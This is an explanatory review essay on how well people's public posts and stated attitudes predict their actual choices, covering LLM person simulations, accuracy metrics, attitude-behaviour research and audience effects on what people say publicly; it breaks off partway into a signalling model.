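# Does What People Write Publicly Predict the Choices They Make?

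## The question and how prediction is scored

People write a great deal publicly, including posts, comments, reviews and stories about their own lives. They also vote, shop, donate and take out loans. Psychologists, political scientists and marketing researchers have long asked how well the writing predicts such choices. The question has become practical since researchers began using large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to imitate particular individuals. Many papers call such an imitation a digital twin. A plainer name is person simulation, meaning a language model prompted or trained to answer as one particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the applications that attract developers. An AI system that makes or carries out decisions for one person is called a personal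 agent, and its quality depends on how much the available data reveal about that person's choices.

Public text is anything a person writes for others to read, under their own name or from a stable account. A self-report is what a person says when asked in a survey or interview. A behavioural record is a log of what a person did, such as a voter file or purchase history.

Suppose we want to predict whether Dina, who posts several times a week in support of her town's animal shelter, will give it money. Her posts are surely some evidence, but people often fail to do what they say they favour or intend (psychologists call this the attitude-behaviour gap), and a post has an audience, which a bank transfer usually lacks. We also have to decide first whether a correct prediction means that Dina gives at all, that she gives more than her neighbours do, or only that she says she will give. Studies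 differ on this, and the choice can make the same simulation look excellent or nearly useless.

### What studies count as behaviour

The easiest way to find out about Dina is to ask her to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely she is to give money to the shelter this year. Her answer is a self-report, but studies often classify such answers as behaviour. Peng and colleagues, for example, write about twins that distort human behaviour, but many of the outcomes they test are stated intentions, such as how willing a person is to share an article or how likely they are to apply for a job.

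A researcher could instead give Dina ten dollars and let her divide it between herself and the shelter. Economists use several such games. In the dictator game, one player splits a sum with another who has no say. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had about a thousand Americans play five such games for real money, and scored those choices separately from the survey answers. The stakes are real but small. Dina would be dividing money she had received minutes earlier and choosing among options that a researcher wrote, knowing that somebody would look at the result.

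One could instead look at the shelter's donor list. A gift there is a costly act, meaning a choice that uses the person's own money, time or opportunities, because the money could have gone to the vet's bill or the rent. But the list can miss gifts. It doesn't record coins dropped in a collecting tin, and Dina's name may be missing only because she gave through her husband's account.

A model that predicts one of these outcomes well may not predict the others, so each needs its own test. A model that predicts a 6 on the survey from "I love this shelter" has predicted one statement from another. Similarly, Park and colleagues suggest that their own surveys may predict attitudes well because the two are similar kinds of data. In their study, richer self-reports improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in the games.

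### Ranking many people, or knowing one

The shelter has 4,000 followers and enough volunteers to call a hundred of them. It needs to rank followers by how likely they are to give money. It doesn't need to predict whether Dina would rather give money or walk dogs. A personal agent acting for Dina has nearly the opposite job. It serves one person and must predict which of many options she would take up.

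Psychologists who study first impressions have separate names for these skills. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* (Jaksic and Schlegel, 2020) defines trait accuracy as the ability to tell people apart on one trait, for instance whether one person is more agreeable than another. Profile accuracy is the ability to order the traits within one person, for instance whether she is more agreeable than she is extraverted. Researchers usually measure both with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two series rise and fall together. They compute it across people for trait accuracy and across traits or questions for profile accuracy.

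The correlation across questions has a weakness, which invented figures for Dina make plain.

| How likely are you to ... (1 to 7) | Average answer | Dina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| give money to the shelter | 5 | 6 |
| speak at a council meeting | 2 | 2 |
| sign a petition | 6 | 5 |
| volunteer for a weekend | 3 | 3 |

Someone who has never heard of Dina can predict her answers with a correlation of 0.90 by giving the average answer to each question. Like nearly everyone, she finds signing easier than public speaking, but she also has an unusual preference for giving over signing, which the averages miss. Jaksic and Schlegel warn that because people's profiles resemble one another, a judge who assigns everybody the typical profile can score well. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* illustrates the problem with a perceiver, Paige, who may judge a target, Tyler,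 accurately because she picked up cues from him or because she knows what people are generally like. To separate the two, researchers remove the average profile first and score what remains, which they call distinctive accuracy.

Conversely, a simple count of posts about the shelter might rank its followers quite well by their chance of giving, but it wouldn't help decide whether Dina should spend her free Saturday with the dogs or with her sister.

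Published studies sometimes disagree because of this difference. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier version of the study by Park's group reported much higher correlations than they did, but that it computed them across questions for each participant, while they computed theirs across participants for each question. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for the same simulations and found high correlations within each person but low ones across people.

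### Accuracy, error and the average answer

Where answers are categories, such as yes or no, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that match exactly. Where answers lie on a scale, researchers often start from the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and answer with the sign ignored. Peng and colleagues turn it into an accuracy score by dividing by the width of the scale:

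accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6. If a person answers 5 and the simulation predicts 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

Suppose four of the shelter's followers answer the question about giving money. Anna answers 4, Ben and Carl answer 5, and Dina answers 6. We now compare how well three methods predict these answers.

| Predictions for Anna, Ben, Carl and Dina | Mean absolute error | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
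|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.917 | none, since nothing varies |
| 5, 6, 6, 7 | 1.0 | 0.833 | 1.00 |
| a random whole number from 1 to 7 each time | 1.93 on average | 0.679 on average | 0 on average |

Predicting 5 for everyone gives 1 − 0.5/6 = 0.917, the best accuracy in the table, but doesn't distinguish between the people. The predictions that are a point too high are less accurate but put all four people in the right order, which is all the telephone volunteers need. Even random numbers score 0.679, so a score that looks respectable may reflect no knowledge of the people. The ranking can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an illustration by Peng and colleagues, two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Predicting 3 and 3 misses by one point on average, and so does predicting 3 and 5, but only 3 and 5 puts the two people in the right order.

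The row of fives is an example of the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average human answer to a question (the "item") for everybody. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use it to test whether a simulation captures anything about the individual. They compute each person's baseline from other people's answers only. With four people, excluding the person's own answer lowers the baseline's accuracy from 0.917 to 0.889, but with a thousand the difference is negligible. The baseline requires real answers to the target question, which a simulation working only from a description of the person doesn't have, so it is more a standard for judging simulations than an alternative to them. Still, if a simulation can't beat the baseline on a given measure, that measure provides no evidence that its information about the individual was useful. Ahn and colleagues found six studies that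 had compared simulations with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported how the simulations compared with this baseline.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalent is to predict the most common answer, which is very hard to beat on accuracy when the act is rare. If 5 in every 100 followers gave money last year, predicting that nobody gives is 95% accurate. A model that flags 20 of the 100 as likely givers, and catches 4 of the 5, is only 83% accurate, but it is more useful to a fundraiser, who could reach most of the givers by contacting just those 20 people.

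A model can match the average human answer without predicting how each person answers. In one case in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a model's mean answer to a survey item was 1.99, against a human mean of 2.07, though it had given virtually the same answer for every respondent. Matching the spread of answers as well would still not show that the model predicts individuals. Ahn and colleagues observe that shuffling a set of predictions among the participants leaves the average and the spread unchanged, even though each prediction is now assigned to the wrong person.

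Their own measure gives no credit for predicting the average for everyone. They subtract the item mean from every answer and every prediction, which leaves each person's deviation from the mean. Dina's is +1 on giving money and −1 on signing. They then correlate the actual deviations with the predicted ones over all pairs of person and question, and square the result. This measure ignores errors of level and scale, so it needs a measure of error beside it. For example, predictions that make every deviation half its actual size still score a perfect 1.

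### What one answer is made of

Ahn and colleagues also split the deviation itself, which makes four parts in all. Take Anna's 4, again with invented numbers:

| Part of the answer | Anna |
|---|---|
| Item mean: what people answer on average | 5.0 |
| General tendency: Anna answers slightly low on most questions | −0.1 |
| Person-by-item signal: her lasting coolness towards this particular request | −0.4 |
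| Noise: her mood, a misreading, a bill that came that morning | −0.5 |
| Answer | 4.0 |

A person's general tendency shifts all their answers in the same direction. The person-by-item signal is the stable remainder specific to one person on one question. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who, compared with most people, likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. Dina's deviations on her four questions were +1, 0, −1 and 0. These average to zero, so she has no general tendency on those questions, and her deviations must be person-by-item signal or noise. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues examined, the person-by-item signal was much larger than the general tendency.

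A description of a person, including one drawn from their public writing, can help predict the person-by-item signal only if it is relevant to the item. Dina's posts are relevant to whether she gives to the shelter, but they are probably not relevant to her choice of pension, however many there are.

A single answer cannot show how much of a deviation will last. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) treats a survey answer as one noisy observation of the person's attitude, and the noise can be estimated by asking again. Suppose the four followers answer the same question a month later, and Anna now says 5, Ben 5, Carl 4 and Dina 6. Suppose also that Anna's stable position was 4.5 both times. Her answer rose from 4 to 5 because her noise went from −0.5 to +0.5. The agreement between people's earlier and later answers is called the test-retest ceiling. Comparing a simulation's accuracy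 with this ceiling avoids blaming the simulation for failing to predict answers that people themselves do not repeat.

Results depend heavily on how one applies the ceiling. Many studies divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own retest accuracy and report the ratio. The four followers' answers moved by half a point on average between the two rounds, so their retest accuracy is 0.917. Predicting 5 for everybody also scored 0.917, which makes the ratio 100%. A reader could wrongly conclude that this constant prediction captures the differences between followers as well as their own earlier answers do. The earlier answers correlate 0.5 with the later ones across people, while the constant prediction has no defined correlation because it never varies.

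The retest correlation is not a strict ceiling, because people's earlier answers contain noise of their own and a better predictor could exceed that correlation. If noise in one round is unrelated to noise in the next, a retest correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in people's deviations is stable, and no predictor can explain more than that half. A predictor that matched everyone's stable position exactly would reach a correlation of about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. No ceiling can be computed for many recorded acts, such as buying a first house, because they can't be repeated.

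Researchers were splitting such scores into components long before language models existed. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) examined experiments in which one person, the judge, filled in a questionnaire as they thought another person would. It showed that the usual accuracy score, which investigators had been calling "empathy", mixed four things: whether the judge used the same region of the scale as other people, knew who tends to answer high, knew which items are popular, and could tell people apart on particular items.

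Cronbach also worked out how boldly a judge should differentiate. Write s for the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of people's actual answers to an item, p for the spread of the predictions, and r for the correlation between the two. Once the averages match, the mean squared error is

p² + s² − 2rps

which is smallest when p = r × s. Let s be 1 and r be 0.4, which is a real but modest ability to tell people apart. A judge who predicts the average for everyone has an error of 1.00. A judge who uses that modest ability and spreads the predictions as widely as the true answers has an error of 1.20, which is worse than knowing nothing about anybody. Shrinking the predictions to a spread of 0.4 brings the error down to 0.84. Weak evidence about a person therefore does help, provided the predictor moves only a little way from the average on the strength of it. Cronbach applied the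 point to teachers: one who knows little about the particular needs of a pupil should probably stay with the lesson that suits the typical pupil, because drastic changes based on poor information may do harm.

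## How well attitudes and intentions predict behaviour

Under Cronbach's rule, a guess about Dina should move further from the average when the evidence correlates more strongly with what she does. Psychologists have estimated this correlation since the 1930s for two kinds of evidence, attitudes and intentions. An attitude is how favourably or unfavourably a person views something, such as the shelter or giving to it, and an intention is a plan to do a particular thing. Posts often express attitudes and sometimes intentions, so if Dina's private views are a poor guide to her giving, the opinions in her posts will probably be a poor guide too.

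### Early doubts

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places they visited refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask these places whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

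LaPiere's 1934 article became the standard illustration of people saying one thing and doing another, but the comparison has several flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk or waiter who had served the couple. Nearly half the places never replied. The letter asked about a whole ethnic group, while the staff had met two particular travellers, often in the company of a white professor. And because only one place turned the couple away, there was almost no variation in behaviour for attitudes to predict. The replies greatly overstated how often the couple would be refused, but they could not show whether prejudiced owners refuse guests more often than tolerant ones do. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, add that later writers have commonly misread LaPiere. By an attitude he meant a tendency to act in a certain way, and he was warning researchers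 not to assume that a questionnaire measures it.

Stephen Corey's 1937 study compared individual students' attitudes to cheating with their actual cheating. Corey measured their attitudes, then let them mark their own tests after he had secretly marked them himself. According to Armitage and Christian's review of this research, the correlation between attitude and cheating was 0.02, even though Corey had used an established and reliable scale.

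By 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker had gathered 42 studies, on subjects ranging from ethnic groups to jobs and breastfeeding. According to Frymier's textbook, the correlations between attitudes and behaviour ranged from near zero to 0.60, and most were quite low. Wicker concluded that attitudes probably do not predict behaviour. His evidence included a summary of fifteen studies that, according to Kruglanski, compared employees' attitudes to their work with their employers' ratings of their performance. It's hard to see why that correlation should be high, since people who love their jobs can still work slowly.

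### Matching the attitude to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in the 1970s that many researchers had measured the wrong attitude. A person's attitude to religion, for example, is too general to predict well whether they will attend church this Sunday. Ajzen and Fishbein argued that the attitude and the act should match in action, target, context and time. The question "Do you like animals?" doesn't match Dina's donation in any of these respects. A matching question would ask how she feels about giving money (action) to this shelter (target) through its website (context) before the end of the month (time).

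Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed in 1979 how much this can matter. They asked women about contraception and recorded two years later whether they had used the pill. The correlation with use rose as the question became more specific:

| Attitude towards ... | Correlation with use of the pill |
|---|---|
| birth control | 0.08 |
| the pill | 0.32 |
| using the pill | 0.53 |
| using the pill in the next two years | 0.57 |

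Later reviews disagreed with Wicker's conclusion. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, combined 88 studies and found that attitudes substantially predict future behaviour, and predict it better when the measures of attitude and behaviour are equally specific. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) combined 797 studies and put the average correlation at 0.41 for an act of average difficulty under average social pressure. That correlation is meaningful, but it leaves more than 80% of the variance in behaviour unexplained. An older review, *Attitudes and behavior*, warned against treating attitudes as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures".

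To match a question closely to an act, someone has to ask about almost exactly that act, but people choose for themselves what to write about in public. A post such as "I love this shelter" includes a target but no action, context or time. Davidson and Jaccard's results suggest that most posts belong with the weaker predictors near the top of their table.

### The theory of planned behaviour

Ajzen later explained how an attitude leads to an act. His account, which he reviewed in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, became one of the most widely used in the field. Suppose Dina is deciding whether to give the shelter fifty dollars this month.

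The theory begins with her beliefs about what the gift would lead to. Each belief counts in proportion to how strongly she holds it and how much she values the outcome:

attitude = sum of (strength of belief × value of outcome)

If she is 90% sure that the money will help the dogs, which she values at +3, and 50% sure that it will leave her short before payday, which she values at −2, her attitude is (0.9 × 3) + (0.5 × −2) = +1.7. The subjective norm is the social pressure she perceives, which depends on whether she thinks her sister and friends would approve and on how much she wants to comply with them. Perceived behavioural control is how easy she thinks the act would be for her, given her money, time and likely obstacles.

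Attitude, norms and perceived control together shape a person's intention, and the intention leads to the act. Perceived control is also linked directly to the act, because people who feel able to do something may try harder, and because their sense of control partly reflects real obstacles that can stop them despite a firm intention. People misjudge how much control they have, so perceived control is an imperfect stand-in for actual control.

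Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, tested each link in the theory using 185 published studies. Attitude, norm and perceived control explained 39% of the variance in intentions. Intention and perceived control explained 27% of the variance in behaviour, of which perceived control added only about two percentage points. The norm was the weakest predictor of intention, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.49 for attitude. Poor measurement partly explains this, because many researchers had used only one question about social pressure. The norm's correlation with intention was 0.38 when measured with several questions and 0.28 when measured with one.

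The figures for health behaviour are somewhat lower. *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* (McEachan, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier meta-analysis of studies that measured behaviour at a later date, in which intention and perceived control explained 19.3% of the variance in behaviour. The paper also divides social norms into what other people approve of and what other people do. In another meta-analysis it cites, approval correlated more strongly with intentions (0.51 against 0.40), but what others do correlated more strongly with behaviour (0.34 against 0.28). People's stated plans may therefore follow others' approval more closely than their behaviour does.

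### The gap between intention and act

Armitage and Conner found an average correlation of 0.47 between intention and behaviour. Suppose half of the shelter's followers intend to give, and half of all followers eventually do. At that correlation, about 74% of those who intended to give would do so, as would 26% of those who did not intend to. Predicting each follower's behaviour from their intention would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for making the same prediction about everyone. Intentions are worth knowing, but a personal agent that carried out every intention would often do something its owner would not have done.

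A correlation also cannot show that the intention caused the act. For example, people with money to spare may be more likely both to plan a gift and to make one. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran addressed this in 2006 by collecting 47 experiments in which researchers had changed the intentions of one group and compared its later behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

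Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, describe the same pattern and report that experimental effects on behaviour, expressed as correlations, are only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 in reviews of correlational studies. This difference is weaker evidence against the influence of intentions than it looks, because the experimental figure depends on how far the treatment shifted intentions. Webb and Sheeran's treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, or about 0.55 standard deviations of behaviour for each standard deviation of intention, which is no lower than the correlational estimates. This calculation assumes that the treatments changed behaviour only through intentions. If they also taught skills or removed obstacles, the effect of intentions was smaller.

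Asking people what they intend to do can also change what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that such questions raised rates of the behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. In one study they describe, a question about exercise raised the share of students who later reported exercising from 14% to 26%. Results from questionnaire studies therefore apply most directly to people whom a researcher has prompted to think about the behaviour, and may not apply exactly to others.

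### When the link is stronger or weaker

An intention can only guide behaviour if the person still holds it when the time comes to act. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman discuss, intentions correlated 0.60 with behaviour when they had stayed stable (36% of variance explained) and 0.27 when they had not (7%). Knowing whether an intention is stable requires measuring it at least twice, so a single post can't show whether its writer still feels the same.

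Attitudes also predict behaviour better when they come to mind easily, a quality psychologists call accessibility. Kraus found this effect, and similar ones for attitudes that people hold with certainty or have formed through direct experience. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 128 experimental conditions, Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín focused on how people form attitudes. They found that attitudes guided later behaviour more strongly when they were easy to recall and remained stable. Someone who has walked the shelter's dogs for a year can probably recall their opinion of the shelter more easily than someone who has just seen its poster.

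Many attitudes are mixed. In *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence*, Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2020) distinguished two ways in which thoughts and feelings can diverge. Inconsistency is the distance between them. Ambivalence requires them to fall on opposite sides of neutral, and it grows as both become more intense. Suppose Ben rates giving at 7 out of 7 for how beneficial it is but at a neutral 4 for how pleasant it is. His inconsistency is 3, but he isn't ambivalent. Carl, who rates it at 7 and 1, is both. The researchers followed 271 adults' diets, 4,933 adolescents' smoking and 909 adults' physical activity. Inconsistency and ambivalence each weakened the link between overall attitude and behaviour, but only inconsistency still did so when they tested the two together. A favourable opinion can therefore be a less reliable predictor even when the feeling that goes with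 it is merely neutral, like Ben's.

Habit can make intentions nearly irrelevant. A person who buys lunch at the same counter every day may well go there tomorrow, despite having resolved to bring sandwiches. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, concluded from a meta-analysis and a study of their own that conscious intentions guide behaviour mainly when people have not learned it well, or when circumstances are unstable or difficult. But intentions seem to predict behaviour better as people gain some experience of an activity, and then worse as it becomes automatic, according to Conner and Norman.

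Finally, people need the opportunity to act. The 2005 meta-analysis found that both social pressure and difficulty weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. Perceived control strengthens the link between intention and behaviour. In 36 tests that Conner and Norman report, the estimated effect of intention on behaviour was 0.56 among people with high perceived control and 0.42 among those with low perceived control. Competing goals also matter, although there is less evidence for this. They changed the strength of the link in six of nine tests with physical activity. Dina may sincerely want to help the shelter but spend the money on her own dog's vet bill instead.

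### Is the gap mostly bad measurement?

Noise lowers correlations, so part of the gap may come from the instruments and not from people. The standard attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not noise. If attitude and behaviour truly correlate at 0.60, but their measures have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, a researcher will observe a correlation of only 0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.38.

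Noise in the attitude questionnaires cannot explain much of the weak link between attitudes and behaviour in some of the best-known studies. Corey's scale was reliable, and so was the one that Melvin DeFleur and Frank Westie used in 1958 to measure white students' attitudes to Black people. DeFleur and Westie then asked some of the students to sign releases for a photograph of themselves with a Black person, and found only a modest relationship between the scores and the signatures. Leon Festinger noted that the scale's test-retest correlation over five weeks was 0.96. With that reliability, noise in the scale would have lowered the correlation between scores and signatures by only about 2%. Conner and Norman cite a larger body of evidence on health, in which correcting for measurement error raised the correlation between intention and behaviour only from 0.40 to 0.43. Such corrections can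 miss some noise, especially if they are based on how well answers from a single sitting agree. A 1989 study by Yi and co-authors showed that whether attitudes appear to affect behaviour entirely through intentions depends partly on how reliably the intentions are measured.

Many studies also rely on people to report their own behaviour. This does not seem to be the main cause of the gap, because the gap usually gets larger when researchers observe the behaviour directly.

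| Source and predictor | Variance explained in self-reported behaviour | Variance explained in observed or recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Armitage and Conner: intention and perceived control, many behaviours | 31% | 20% |
| Conner and Norman: intention and perceived control, physical activity | 26% | 12% |

When people report both their attitudes and their behaviour, they may adjust their answers to look consistent or respectable. Armitage and Conner describe a study of tax evasion in which attitudes and perceived norms correlated with the evasion people admitted to, but not with the evasion recorded in official documents. This suggests that attitudes had more to do with admitting evasion than with committing it, although tax records can miss undetected evasion.

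Poor matching may also widen the gap. Conner and Norman point out that some researchers ask people whether they intend to meet an exercise guideline, such as five sessions a week, and then measure the total energy they use. Measures of observed behaviour may also be noisier, especially if researchers record the behaviour only once. Armitage and Conner's percentages come from multiple correlations of 0.55 for self-reports and 0.44 for observed behaviour. Noise alone could explain that difference if the observed measures were about 64% as reliable as the self-reports.

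Energy saving is a partial exception. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* (Carrus, Tiberio and colleagues, 2021) covered studies published between 2007 and 2017. Attitudes correlated 0.57 with intentions but only 0.31 with self-reported behaviour. Their correlation with actual behaviour was 0.34, but this was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.67, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Intentions correlated 0.30 with behaviour overall, with no significant difference between self-reported and actual behaviour.

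Together, these results make it unlikely that poor measurement explains most of the gap. If we generously assume a reliability of 0.90 for the questionnaires and 0.64 for the observed behaviour, Armitage and Conner's correlation of 0.44 rises to about 0.58, which still leaves two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

However, a single act can be a very unreliable sign of what a person generally does. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman showed this in 1976 with 44 residents of a New England town. They measured the residents' attitudes to the environment and, over the following months, gave them fourteen opportunities to act, including signing petitions, picking up litter and putting out recycling. Attitudes had an average correlation of 0.29 with the single acts, but a correlation of 0.62 with an index that combined all fourteen.

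The arithmetic is similar to that of attenuation. If each of k acts correlates r with the attitude, and the acts correlate c with one another on average, then

correlation with the sum = r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

When the acts are added together, whatever they have in common accumulates, while the effects of circumstances particular to each occasion partly cancel out. With r at 0.29, k at 14 and c at 0.16, the formula gives 0.62, so Weigel and Newman's result is about what one would expect if the acts were only loosely related to one another.

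Adding up acts helps a fundraiser who wants to know which followers will support the shelter over the coming year, but not a personal agent that has to predict whether Dina would give on one particular Saturday. A bill that arrived that morning may determine whether she gives that day, though its effect would average out over a year. For a single act, the relevant figure is the correlation of 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance.

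## What changes between a private view and a public post

Most of the attitudes in those studies came from questionnaires that researchers asked people to fill in, but nobody asked Dina to post. Before a reader can learn from her page that she likes the shelter, she has to be someone who posts, choose the shelter as a subject, consider who will see the post and decide how to word it. Evidence about her private view can be lost or changed at each step, and that view was only a moderate guide to her behaviour to begin with.

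### Who posts

Many people who use social media write nothing there. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a summary of surveys by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 49% of adult users actively post, share or comment. The figure was 61% in 2024, but the survey method has changed, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

People who do post differ widely in how much they write. In 2021 the most active quarter of American Twitter users wrote 97% of the tweets, as The Star (2021) reported from Pew Research Center research. The average user in that quarter therefore wrote 97 times as many tweets as the average user in the rest. Gutelle (2024) reports Pew's finding that the most active quarter of TikTok users posted 98% of the videos. A method that predicts choices from public text may therefore work well for prolific writers but have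 almost no text to use for everyone else.

Political writing comes from an especially small group. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes a recurring finding that a tiny minority of very active users produces the vast majority of political content. These users also tend to have stronger feelings than other people. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, analysed two large surveys in which American citizens rated Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. People whose two ratings were further apart posted about politics more often on Facebook and Twitter (now X). Posting became less frequent between 2020 and 2024, but this relationship grew steeper, particularly on X.

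The partisan balance of posts can reverse without most users changing their minds. When Törnberg weighted X users by how often they said they posted, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in 2020, while Republican voters had a modest lead in 2024. Even in 2024, slightly more of the site's users voted Democratic than Republican. Democrats had kept visiting but posted far less, so someone who saw only the posts might have concluded that many users had switched parties.

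Readers seem to mistake busy posters for typical users. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found this in three studies with 1,090 people. According to ScienceBlog's *A Handful of Toxic Accounts Are Warping How Americans See Each Other*, participants thought about 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, but the share in the platform's data was 3%.

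When we look at a single person, silence is the hardest thing to interpret. Anna has never posted about the shelter. That tells us very little if she never posts about anything, but if she writes every week about other local charities, it suggests that the shelter matters less to her than they do.

### Choosing a subject, an audience and the words

Even prolific writers leave most of their lives out of their public writing, sometimes for reasons other than secrecy. *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* (2024) mentions people's reluctance to share unoriginal opinions as one source of distortion. If thirty neighbours have already praised the shelter's new kennels, Carl may agree but see no point in repeating them.

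Caution also affects what people post. In Ofcom's survey, 49% of adults worried that their posts might cause them problems in the future, up from 43% a year earlier. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed at length had stopped posting, and others preferred posts that soon disappear. The posts that stay online may increasingly be the ones their writers consider safe.

What seems safe to write depends on who might read it. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared people to actors who manage the impression they make on an audience. A waiter may be courteous to customers in the dining room and rude about them in the kitchen. Both manners can be sincere, but the waiter relies on the kitchen door to keep the two audiences apart.

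Online, audiences that would otherwise be separate often merge, which researchers call context collapse. Dina's sister, her employer and the shelter's manager may all read the same post. In a 2011 study, Alice Marwick and danah boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined they were writing for. The users could not know exactly who would read their tweets, so they pictured an audience, and some avoided certain subjects because the wrong person might see the tweets. A stranger who reads Dina's posts later doesn't know whom she was picturing, so they can't easily tell what she left out.

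Sometimes people go further and misstate what they want. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989. Many citizens who disliked their government professed support for it, so each of them underestimated how many others felt the same. People can instead say nothing, as Morales and Samahita point out. A false statement can mislead someone trying to predict behaviour, whereas silence only leaves them with less evidence.

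Whether people express an opinion publicly can depend on how they can justify it. In the *Justifying Dissent* (2023) experiments, liberals were more willing to post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police if it implied that they had first read credible scientific evidence. This wording also made them seem less prejudiced and reduced the social penalties they faced. In experiments with conservatives, similar justifications made it easier to express anti-immigrant views. Two people with the same opinion may therefore behave differently in public because only one has a respectable reason to give.

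### An experiment with private and public answers

Researchers can isolate the effect of an audience by asking similar people the same questions, some in private and others in public. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) did this with undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses. The analysis covered 1,699 students in three waves between 2019 and 2023.

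The students first decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give to a charity if they won. At Santa Barbara, the charity's work includes helping women who have experienced sexual harassment in higher education. At San Diego, the charity was Athlete Ally, which advocates including transgender women in women's sports.

Braghieri then randomly assigned the students to one of two conditions. Students in the private condition read a promise that about 200 fellow students would see only combined results and that nobody, including the research team, would connect answers with names. Students in the public condition read a warning that those same fellow students would see each participant's individual answers. They also read that the laboratory's system already had their names, and at San Diego another screen displayed the participant's name. The warning was partly a bluff, at least in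 the first wave, because Braghieri removed the names before sharing any answers.

All the students then rated their agreement with fifteen statements from 0 to 10. Ten were about sensitive subjects, such as removing Confederate statues, paying reparations for slavery, deporting illegal immigrants and allowing blackface at Halloween. The other five were placebos about less sensitive subjects, such as import tariffs and abolishing the penny. Other students had already indicated which answers were more acceptable on campus, and the more acceptable answer was always closer to the average view of liberal students.

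Public answers to the sensitive questions shifted towards the socially acceptable side. On the eight sensitive statements that appeared in all three waves, the average shifts ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 points, or 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations. Most of these shifts were too small on their own to rule out chance, but all eight went in the same direction. An index of the statements shifted by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on which statement Braghieri left out, while the placebo index barely moved. Braghieri (2021), a working paper, reported a larger shift of 0.24 standard deviations for the first wave alone, so the shifts in the later waves must have been smaller.

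The average also hides differences between students. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that independents and Republicans adjusted their answers more than Democrats did. In the first wave, the gap between liberals and everyone else was about one and a half times as large in private as in public.

Students in that wave also answered an open question about whether it was acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. The share who clearly approved was about 10 percentage points higher in the public condition, compared with a baseline of 30%. Answers containing the phrase "freedom of speech" were five times as likely to come from the private condition. The prospect of an audience therefore affected the reasons students gave as well as their numerical answers.

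### When a distorted answer is still informative

People who read many letters of recommendation know that "good" can mean mediocre. If every letter exaggerates to the same extent, readers can correct for it and lose nothing. Braghieri uses a signalling model, a mathematical account of what people reveal when they care about how others will interpret them, to work out when such a correction is possible. In the model, a person chooses the statement x that gives the highest value of

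u = ς × s × r × E(π | x) − c(x, π)

Here π is the person's private position, with higher values earning more approval, and E(π | x) is the position that the audience infers from the statement x. How much this inference matters to the person depends on how susceptible they are to social image (ς), how sensitive the topic is (s) and what share of the audience will hear the statement (r). The last term, c(x, π), is the discomfort of misstating one's view, which grows with the size of the misstatement.

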